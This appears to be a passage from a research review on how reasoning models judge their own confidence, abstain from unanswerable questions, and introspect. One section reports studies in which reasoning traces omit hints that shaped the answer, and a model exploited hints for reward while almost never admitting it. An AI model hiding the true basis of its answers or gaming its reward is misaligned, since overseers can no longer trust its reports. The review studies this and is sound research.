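Liu and colleagues used their probes to check the activations after each segment of the trace. When a probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable, the software inserted a stern warning not to make assumptions and pushed the model to finish. This raised the abstention rate to between 61% and 78% and changed accuracy on solvable problems by at most 2.5 points.

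Most of the improvement seems to come from the warning. Without it, the abstention rate for R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached only 26%, compared with 61% for the full method. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they already mentioned in the prompt that information might be missing, and the model correctly declined 79% of unanswerable questions with or without the probe. With the probe, it also wrongly declined 33% of the answerable ones.

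### Stopping a trace that keeps expressing doubt

Xie and colleagues ignore the activations and look for doubt in the text. They compared traces from complete word problems with traces from versions missing key information, and extracted 102 phrases typical of the latter, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". These are more specific than the "wait" that s1.1 writes on all kinds of questions. Every 250 tokens, a program calculates the density of these phrases so far:

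$$u(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of doubt phrases in the first } \ell \text{ tokens}}{\ell}$$

The program stops the model if the density passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the team takes a set of traces from solvable problems and records the highest density in each. If there are 199 traces and the team wants to stop the model on at most 5% of solvable problems, the threshold is the 190th value in ascending order. If a new solvable problem resembles the old ones, its highest density is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above the threshold is then at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This step needs no examples of unsolvable problems, which is useful because nobody can foresee every way that users' questions will be flawed.

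On average across 12 reasoning models, this rule stopped 49% to 75% of the unsolvable problems on four mathematics test sets and 3% to 6% of the solvable ones. A more cautious version stopped 47% to 71% of the unsolvable problems and 1% to 4% of the solvable ones. False alarms also stayed low on the test sets where the probes had failed. Without intervention, the models declined at most 9% of the unsolvable problems, and with prompts to be careful, they declined at most 16%.

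After the method stops a trace, the developer still has to decide what the user will see, so stopping alone is not an abstention. The method also can't catch a model that ignores a flaw without mentioning it, or one that finishes before the first check at 250 tokens. It doesn't need access to activations, but it does need the text of the trace, which some companies hide.

### Rewarding a model for declining

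Training can deal with the problem more directly by including unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for declining them. Tsvilodub and colleagues also reward it for stopping once it has noticed that something is missing. If a trace has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. The last term is zero if the trace never mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then declines. Its reward is 0.625. If it declines after sentence 12 instead, its reward is 0.92.

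The team trained four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. After training, the models abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by an average of 15 or 18 points (the paper gives both figures). Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and their reasoning traces became 44% shorter.

Most of the increase in abstention seems to come from practising on unanswerable questions, although the paper's title credits efficient reasoning. Training with a reward for correct outcomes alone often increased abstention more than training with the full reward, which also favours shorter reasoning. On AbstentionBench questions about missing information and similar problems, the three smaller models declined 69% of unanswerable questions before training, 77% after training with the full reward and 85% after training with the simpler one. The simpler reward reduced accuracy on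 the answerable questions from 72% to 69%, while the full reward left it unchanged. Rewarding shorter reasoning therefore limits the harm to other answers, and it also saves computation.

After the full training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrongly declined 18% of answerable questions, compared with 33% for the probe method. It also declined 83% of unanswerable questions, slightly more than the probe method did.

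Liang and colleagues wanted their model to explain what is missing as well as decline. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate examples of good abstentions, and then used reinforcement learning. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies the problem. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The table compares the result, Abstain-R1, with the original model and several alternatives:

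| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

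Abstain-R1 declined far more unanswerable questions than the original model, and it wrongly declined only slightly more answerable ones. But putting five examples in the original model's prompt produced most of the same increase, so that model could already decline and mainly needed to be shown how. Abstain-R1 was also about 10 points less accurate than the version trained only on answerable questions. The training and test questions came largely from the same datasets, and the improvements were smaller on two unfamiliar benchmarks, at about 10 and 9 points.

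The effect of the penalty follows from the size of the rewards. Suppose the model gets 70% of answerable questions right and correctly explains 80% of the flaws, and let $a$ be the probability that a question is answerable. Answering earns $0.7a$ on average. Declining earns $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$ if the question is unanswerable and −1 if it isn't, so the model should decline when

$$0.86(1-a) - a > 0.7a, \quad\text{or}\quad a < 0.34$$

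Without the penalty, the cut-off rises to 0.55, so the model can earn more by declining even when the question is slightly more likely to be answerable than not.

Under this reward, a model that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question loses no points for a wild guess but loses one for saying "I don't know". The training therefore teaches the model to admit that a question is flawed, but discourages it from admitting its own ignorance. AbstentionBench has a similar limitation. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model gets no credit for declining an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer.

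### When the model doesn't know the fact

Factual questions with known answers are a better test of whether a model recognises its own ignorance. Zeng and colleagues counted how many questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA each model declined. Most of these questions have answers, although some in FreshQA contain false premises.

| Models | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
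| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined to answer roughly half of the questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B attempted nearly all of them. R1-Distill was right on only 3.7% of the questions that Qwen2.5 declined, giving about 90 right answers and over 2,300 wrong ones. Its average confidence in these answers was about 75%, estimated as in the previous section.

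Qwen2.5 seems to have chosen well which questions to decline. The distilled model, which is closely related, was right on 17.5% of the questions that both models attempted, and less often on those Qwen2.5 declined. Some of this difference may come from the mix of benchmarks, because FreshQA is much easier than SimpleQA.

The distilled model may never have had the ability to decline questions. DeepSeek trained it from the Qwen2.5 base model, so it skipped the instruction tuning in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct presumably learned to say "I don't know". The reasoning models in the AbstentionBench comparison started from instruction-tuned models, so their lower rates of declining are better evidence that they lost some of this ability. Reasoning models do not always decline less often, however. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was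 also better calibrated.

A model can learn to decline questions it would get wrong. One method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether this really teaches a model to recognise its mistakes. A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold, or simply because it knows more answers. To separate these effects, they compared methods at the same answer rate. If a method answers a share $c$ of the questions, its error rate among those answers is

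$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects 5 of these and declines 20 questions, 17 of which the original model got wrong. That leaves 18 errors in 80 answers, an error rate of 22.5%. The formula also gives 0.5 − 0.0625 − 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.225.

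The team applied this to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. For comparison, they took the models from before TruthRL training, sampled several answers to each question, and withheld the answer when the samples disagreed too much in meaning. Of the answers withheld this way, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL training made the models better at answering questions, but they were no better than this simple check at choosing which ones to decline.

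TruthRL is also hard to adjust. With a reward of $r_{\text{abs}}$ for declining, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $(1+r_{\text{abs}})/2$. Raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 moves this cut-off from 25% to 75%, which should make the model decline many more questions. Yet in eight of nine tests, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across three rewards in this range. The models had evidently not learned to weigh their chance of being right against the reward.

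The team's alternative, called TAPS, trains the model only to answer accurately, then uses a probe or another measure of confidence to withhold doubtful answers. A developer can change how often the system declines by moving the confidence threshold, without retraining the model. When the methods answered the same share of questions, TAPS with a probe had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain.

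TAPS's advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where the error rate was 5 points lower with TAPS. On one set of factual questions, for example, Qwen3-8B answered about half with either method, but 37% of those answers were wrong with TruthRL and 33% with TAPS. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models.

Withholding answers also means losing some right ones. In the comparison with TruthRL, about 15% of the withheld answers had been right. At that rate, a system that declines half of all questions loses seven or eight right answers per hundred questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

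## Does a model consult its own state or only reread its reasoning?

When a reasoning model ends its trace with "90% confident", the number could reflect something in the model's activations that no reader of the text can see, which would be special access. Or it could be inference from text, where the model works out the number from the question and the trace, as a careful reader could. For example, any reader would see signs of uncertainty in a trace that switches between three candidate answers.

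A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. Anyone can read the text, so any special access a model has to its own state would have to come from the weights. The natural test is to give the same text to a different model. Under the definition in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models can work it out. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" passes only if another model couldn't learn it from the training data. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also argues that a model must beat other models that see the same text.

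The two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Test | Special access | Inference from text |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confidence without a trace | Confidence is already informative | Confidence is only as good as a guess from the question and answer |
| Show the trace to another model | The reader does worse than the model that wrote it | An equally capable reader does as well |
| Train another model on this model's past behaviour | The original still predicts itself better | The other model catches up |

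Both could be partly true, and a model might use one source for trivia and the other for long proofs.

### Stated confidence with and without a trace

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting the trace off at a set length, or by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. The model then gave an answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage.

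They compared this stated confidence with semantic entropy, a relative of sampling confidence. The model answers each question ten times without reasoning, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the answers, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. A high value means the model is unsure. Ten short answers use about 14 times as many tokens as one, so the fair comparison is with stated confidence after a trace of similar total length:

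| Questions | Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no trace | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, short trace | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, no trace | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, short trace | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

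On factual questions, the reasoning trace barely changed accuracy but made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, stated confidence came close to the performance of semantic entropy only after about 3,500 tokens. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no internal measure of uncertainty that it can report directly. They think it has to write out alternatives first, and that the confidence it then states is a summary of what it wrote.

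The data don't fully support this conclusion. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without a trace is low, but better than chance. The improvement with thinking is also compatible with special access, because the model might use the trace to write down an internal signal that it can't immediately express as a single number. The scores for semantic entropy and stated confidence refer to different answers. On mathematics, only 25% of the answers judged by semantic entropy were right, compared with 56% of those reached after a trace. The mistakes that remain after a trace may be harder to detect, as in the tests by Cheng's team.

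### Can another model read the confidence off the trace?

In the more direct test, GPT-4o-mini read the trace and predicted which answer the reasoning model would give. It first listed the candidate answers, then chose one, and Podolak and Verma calculated the entropy of its probabilities over the list. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the reasoning model's own confidence.

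The reader had help in this apparently clear win for inference from text. Its instructions for making the list were to include the correct answer even if it never appeared in the trace. Suppose the question asks where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, and Oxford is the only answer in the trace. The list then contains Oxford, Cambridge and "other". The reader may draw on its own knowledge to give Cambridge, the right answer, a probability of 0.3, which produces an entropy of about 0.61. If Cambridge had been the only answer in the trace, the list would have contained no rival answer, and the entropy could have been close to zero. The reader's score can therefore reveal a mistake that isn't apparent from the trace.

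Although the two scores had equal AUROCs, their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. The reasoning model and the reader might each have had some information that the other lacked. Combining the scores would have been one way to test this.

The prompt also told the reasoning model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it worked. One trace contains the sentence "My confidence is high because I've heard it mentioned in the context of Cambridge". A reader can use a statement like this even if it came from an internal signal. A stricter test would remove such statements, withhold the correct answer and use a reader as capable as the original model. The experiment shows that a long trace contains most of the useful information about confidence, but not how the information got there.

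Models do respond to confidence written in their traces, even when it has no basis. *Nudgeability* also tested this in its tool-use experiments by adding one sentence to the end of a model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue thinking before it made its choice. Across nine open-weight reasoning models and two tasks, the sentence of doubt raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the sentence of confidence. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

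Only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability, 2 percentage points more than if the changes had fallen on problems at random. A model with a good internal signal could have ignored the sentence of doubt on problems it was able to solve, so any internal signal these models had did little to reduce the text's effect. The experiment doesn't test whether a model has special access to its own state, because the researchers supplied the sentence.

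### An internal signal that forms with the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside models to find where stated confidence comes from. Their main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model, on trivia questions. Without any chain of thought, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had done worse without a reasoning trace, but Gemma's results show that not every model has this difficulty.

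The team tested whether the model assesses its answer only when it has to write a confidence rating, or does so as it finishes the answer and stores the result. They found a stored signal at the line break immediately after the answer. Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations there raised the model's later rating, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. At the position just before the rating, it peaked in later layers, 30 to 35, which is consistent with the information moving there from the line break.

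To check that the activations at the line break held confidence and not just the content of the answer, the team replaced those for a high-confidence answer with those for a low-confidence answer to a different question. The model's confidence rating fell, although the text of its question and answer was unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. The activations at the line break also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not.

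These interventions are better evidence than a successful probe, because they show that the model uses the signal. The team found supporting evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model. However, the signal may not be private to the model, even though it is internal. In Gemma, it seems to reflect how well the answer fits the question, which another model could judge from the same question and answer. The study doesn't compare Gemma with an outside judge.

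### Do models predict themselves better than others can?

Binder and colleagues made this comparison for behaviour. They asked models about their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's response to the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The models had to reply without a chain of thought, so they couldn't write "Fuji" first and then read off the second letter.

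Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour no better, or barely better, than guessing the most common answer. The team therefore fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score either, since its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% as examples were added.

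The team then changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the data. On prompts where its responses had changed, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

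Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would write and then extracts the requested property. The trained models could not predict the length of their responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because they can't work out a long text internally before writing it. A reasoning model that forecasts its success has the same difficulty. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when models predicted whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

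None of these predictions was about whether the model's answer would be correct. A model can work out internally what it would say, but whether the answer is true also depends on the world. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly, and found that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. Given only the question, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time.

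Those two percentages are less informative than they look, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly and a predictor that always said "correct" would do as well as either model. When the predictors could also see Llama's response, Qwen judged it better than Llama did, evidently because Qwen knows more of the answers. In the Anthropic experiment from 2022, each of two models had slightly higher P(IK) on the questions that only it could answer. This is some evidence that models have special access to whether their own answers are correct, but the advantage seems small enough for better knowledge of the subject to outweigh it.

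### A general idea of what AI models are like

Results for newer models are broadly similar. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways in different situations, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar then measured how well the predictions correlated with the models' behaviour.

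When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a higher correlation with their own behaviour, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. Turning reasoning on improved two of the three newest models' predictions about themselves, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general.

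There may be little for a model to discover about its own ability at this level of detail. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.88 and $c$ is 0.90, the share is 0.04. The team found a share of about this size for accuracy in different subjects. It is small because models mostly do badly in the same subjects, so a model can predict its own results fairly well from which subjects are hard for AI in general, without consulting its own state.

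Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on the models' own records, following Binder's approach. The models learned to predict the behaviours they had trained on, but the training changed those behaviours, and the skill did not carry over broadly to other tests. This doesn't directly contradict Binder's result, which concerned single short responses, because a model can work out one response internally as it reads the question but doesn't compute a rate across hundreds of situations at any one moment.

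*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps other models predict what that model will do. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanations were more helpful. Gemma 3 also showed the effect, even though it has no reasoning traces, which reasoning models might benefit from seeing.

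### Acting on confidence instead of reporting it

A model can copy expressions of self-doubt from its training text, so in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) studied models' choices rather than what they say about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible with a teammate whose record it has seen. It either answers each question itself or passes it to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed along the questions it had got wrong.

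For many of the 17 models, the choice to answer a question or pass it to a teammate matched the model's earlier success on that question more often than chance, after controls for features such as topic, length and how hard people find the question. But the partial correlation between earlier success and choice never exceeded 0.3. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the four question sets. Models often relied on misleading cues. For example, several gave their teammate more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

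The controls can't remove every clue to difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that semantic entropy and solution length are associated with a problem's general difficulty, even among problems the model solved. Like P(IK), the signal behind a model's choices could therefore partly measure general difficulty. Ackerman did not test whether a second model could have made the same choices for the first one.

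The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To avoid its old answer, it has to work out what that answer would have been. Some answers change whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission". The score is

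$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{change rate in the game} - \text{change rate in the neutral version}}{1 - \text{change rate in the neutral version}}$$

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Many models had a positive lift, but the best of them changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also change its answers by picking at random, choosing implausible options or becoming more erratic. Ackerman's checks ruled out these strategies on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. In an earlier report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4.1 moved to its original second choice in 57% of the changed answers on science questions and 71% on factual ones, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the other three options.

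This is fairly good evidence that these models can anticipate an answer without writing it down. It is weaker evidence of special access, because different models often choose the same wrong option, so another model might have avoided it just as well. The three models are also not reasoning models. A model with thinking on could write its usual answer in the trace and then choose another, which would only require reading its own text.

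### Is the trace a trustworthy record?

If models do infer their confidence from the trace, it matters whether the trace shows how they reached the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Young (2026) reports their figures in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, and the traces that left it out tended to be longer. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

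Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints much more often, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the 12, so it acknowledged hints at least slightly more often than in the original test. But the rates depend on the grading method, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

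Users who see only the final answer miss most of these admissions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither.

Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a trace false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that many such traces are incomplete, since no short text could list everything that affected the answer. They sampled multiple explanations from small instruction-tuned models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. When the hint was in the metadata or a visual mark, sampling more explanations made little difference, so incompleteness doesn't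 account for every omission.

The hint experiments bear only indirectly on confidence, which they did not measure. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to choose C, and the model then writes a plausible chemical argument for C. Anyone who judges the answer from the trace, including the model, will credit the argument and overlook the suggestion. Their confidence will probably be too high if the professor is wrong, but 95% confidence could be accurate if the professor is nearly always right, even though the trace gives the wrong reason for it.

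A model's written doubts seem to be more reliable than its reasons. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track which answer DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B favoured as they reasoned. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing alternatives and backtracking from a trace made a model's confidence less accurate. On easy questions that mainly needed recall, though, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. Until then, the activations held information about the model's certainty that the text did not show.

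### Accuracy and introspection are different things

A confidence score can be accurate without any introspection. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the past results of eight models, then had it judge their answers to new questions. Qwen's scores for Gemma 3 27B's answers had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the confidence Gemma stated in words. Qwen had learned what Gemma's mistakes look like from thousands of graded answers, without access to Gemma's activations. A model could learn to judge itself in the same way.

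Introspection doesn't guarantee accurate confidence either. Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer 95% of the time. If it can predict that rate without answering, it has introspected successfully in the sense that Binder and colleagues tested. But if it then reports 95% confidence that the answer is right, it is badly overconfident. Better access to its own activations wouldn't fix this, because they also favour Sydney.

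## How accurate must self-assessment be to be useful?

How accurate a confidence score must be depends on its use. Developers can use it to withhold doubtful answers, attach warnings to them, or decide when a model should think longer or search the web. Withholding answers requires the most accuracy, because users lose every correct answer that the model withholds.

### The price of withholding answers

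Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this loss is large and may stay large. They focus on short factual questions that a model answers from parametric knowledge, especially obscure ones, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

Yona and colleagues' first premise is that developers have made models more accurate mainly by getting them to store more facts, while models have improved much less at recognising where their knowledge ends. The second is that good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, as with the model that always states 60% confidence. If right and wrong answers often receive similar confidence, any cut-off that removes most errors will also remove many right answers. They call this loss the "utility tax". They conjecture that models may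 never discriminate well enough to avoid it, and they think developers are often unwilling to accept it, so models keep guessing.

They estimated the loss with a simulation of 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew the confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble the calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues:

$$\text{right answers: } \mathrm{Beta}(1.8,\,1) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answers: } \mathrm{Beta}(1,\,1.3)$$

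The first distribution leans towards high confidence and the second towards low confidence. Rescaling made the scores almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining loss of right answers had to come from the overlap between the two distributions. The AUROC was 0.71, and cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

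The paper's appendix defines the error rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, including those the model declines. For every 1,000 questions, the results are therefore:

| AUROC | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no declining | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | 8% |
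| 0.95 | over 712 | 50 | under 238 | under 7% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, about one in eight of the answers that users receive is still wrong. A user might reasonably expect "5% errors" to mean that 5% of these answers are wrong, which is a much stricter target. With a cut-off at confidence $\tau$ on the original scale, the simulated model keeps a share $1-\tau^{1.8}$ of its right answers and $(1-\tau)^{1.3}$ of its wrong ones. To meet the stricter target, $\tau$ has to be about 0.985, which leaves 20 right answers and 1 wrong one out of 1,000 questions. This result shows how much the definition of "5% errors" matters, but it isn't a forecast for any real model, because it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near full confidence.

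AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors, either. Suppose two models each get 750 questions right and 250 wrong, and state only "high" or "low" confidence. Model A states low confidence in 60% of its wrong answers and in none of its right ones. Model B states high confidence in 60% of its right answers and in none of its wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. To get down to 50 wrong answers, model A has to withhold all its low-confidence answers and half of its high-confidence ones, which leaves 375 right answers. Model B can give all its high-confidence answers and a fifth of its low-confidence ones, which leaves 510. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of reporting a single score.

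The number of right answers a model loses for each error it avoids by declining also rises with how much the model knows. When the simulated model removes 80% of its errors, it loses 390 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. A model with the same AUROC that got only 400 questions right would lose about 210 right answers to avoid 480 wrong ones. This may be why the small models in the TruthRL comparison seemed to lose so few right answers, since only about 15% of the answers they withheld had been right.

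### Do the premises hold for current models?

Yona and colleagues report that AUROC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The studies they cite mostly used older models and methods. One found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, another found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and a third found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies. Other experiments have found values slightly above this range. For example, semantic entropy reached 0.89 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on factual questions, which is still well below 0.95.

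The claim that the limit is fundamental has less support. The paper cites proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, and that calibrated models must sometimes invent facts of the kind that can't be inferred from other facts. As the paper describes them, these proofs don't set a maximum AUROC. It also cites evidence that probes for truth transfer poorly to new questions, and that training models to confess their misbehaviour works for deliberate violations but not for factual errors. An opposing view is that models represent the truth internally and researchers need better ways to read it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this extends to all obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues provide some support for the opposing view, because when their models failed to answer reversed questions, they could still recognise the answers in a multiple-choice test, although choosing the right answer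 from a list is easier than noticing that one's own answer is wrong.

At least up to the end of 2025, Google's models fit the premise that knowledge has grown faster than awareness of its limits. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that both models had a "hallucination rate" of 88% on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so the newer model knew more but was just as likely to guess when it didn't know.

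However, a hallucination rate measures how often a model chooses to guess, and a model may guess even when it has a good internal sign that it is wrong. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* shows how much this choice varies. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then added a short instruction describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average before the change, and declined under 1% after it. Epoch AI has used this instruction since August 2026, so its newer scores measure what models know and no longer show when they would decline.

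This weakens another piece of evidence in the paper by Yona and colleagues. They plotted earlier SimpleQA Verified results and found that most leading models answered nearly everything, while the more cautious ones gave fewer right answers. No model combined many right answers with few errors. If a few sentences in the prompt can make a model answer almost every question, the lack of such a model may partly reflect how developers want their models to behave, rather than a limit on how well models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

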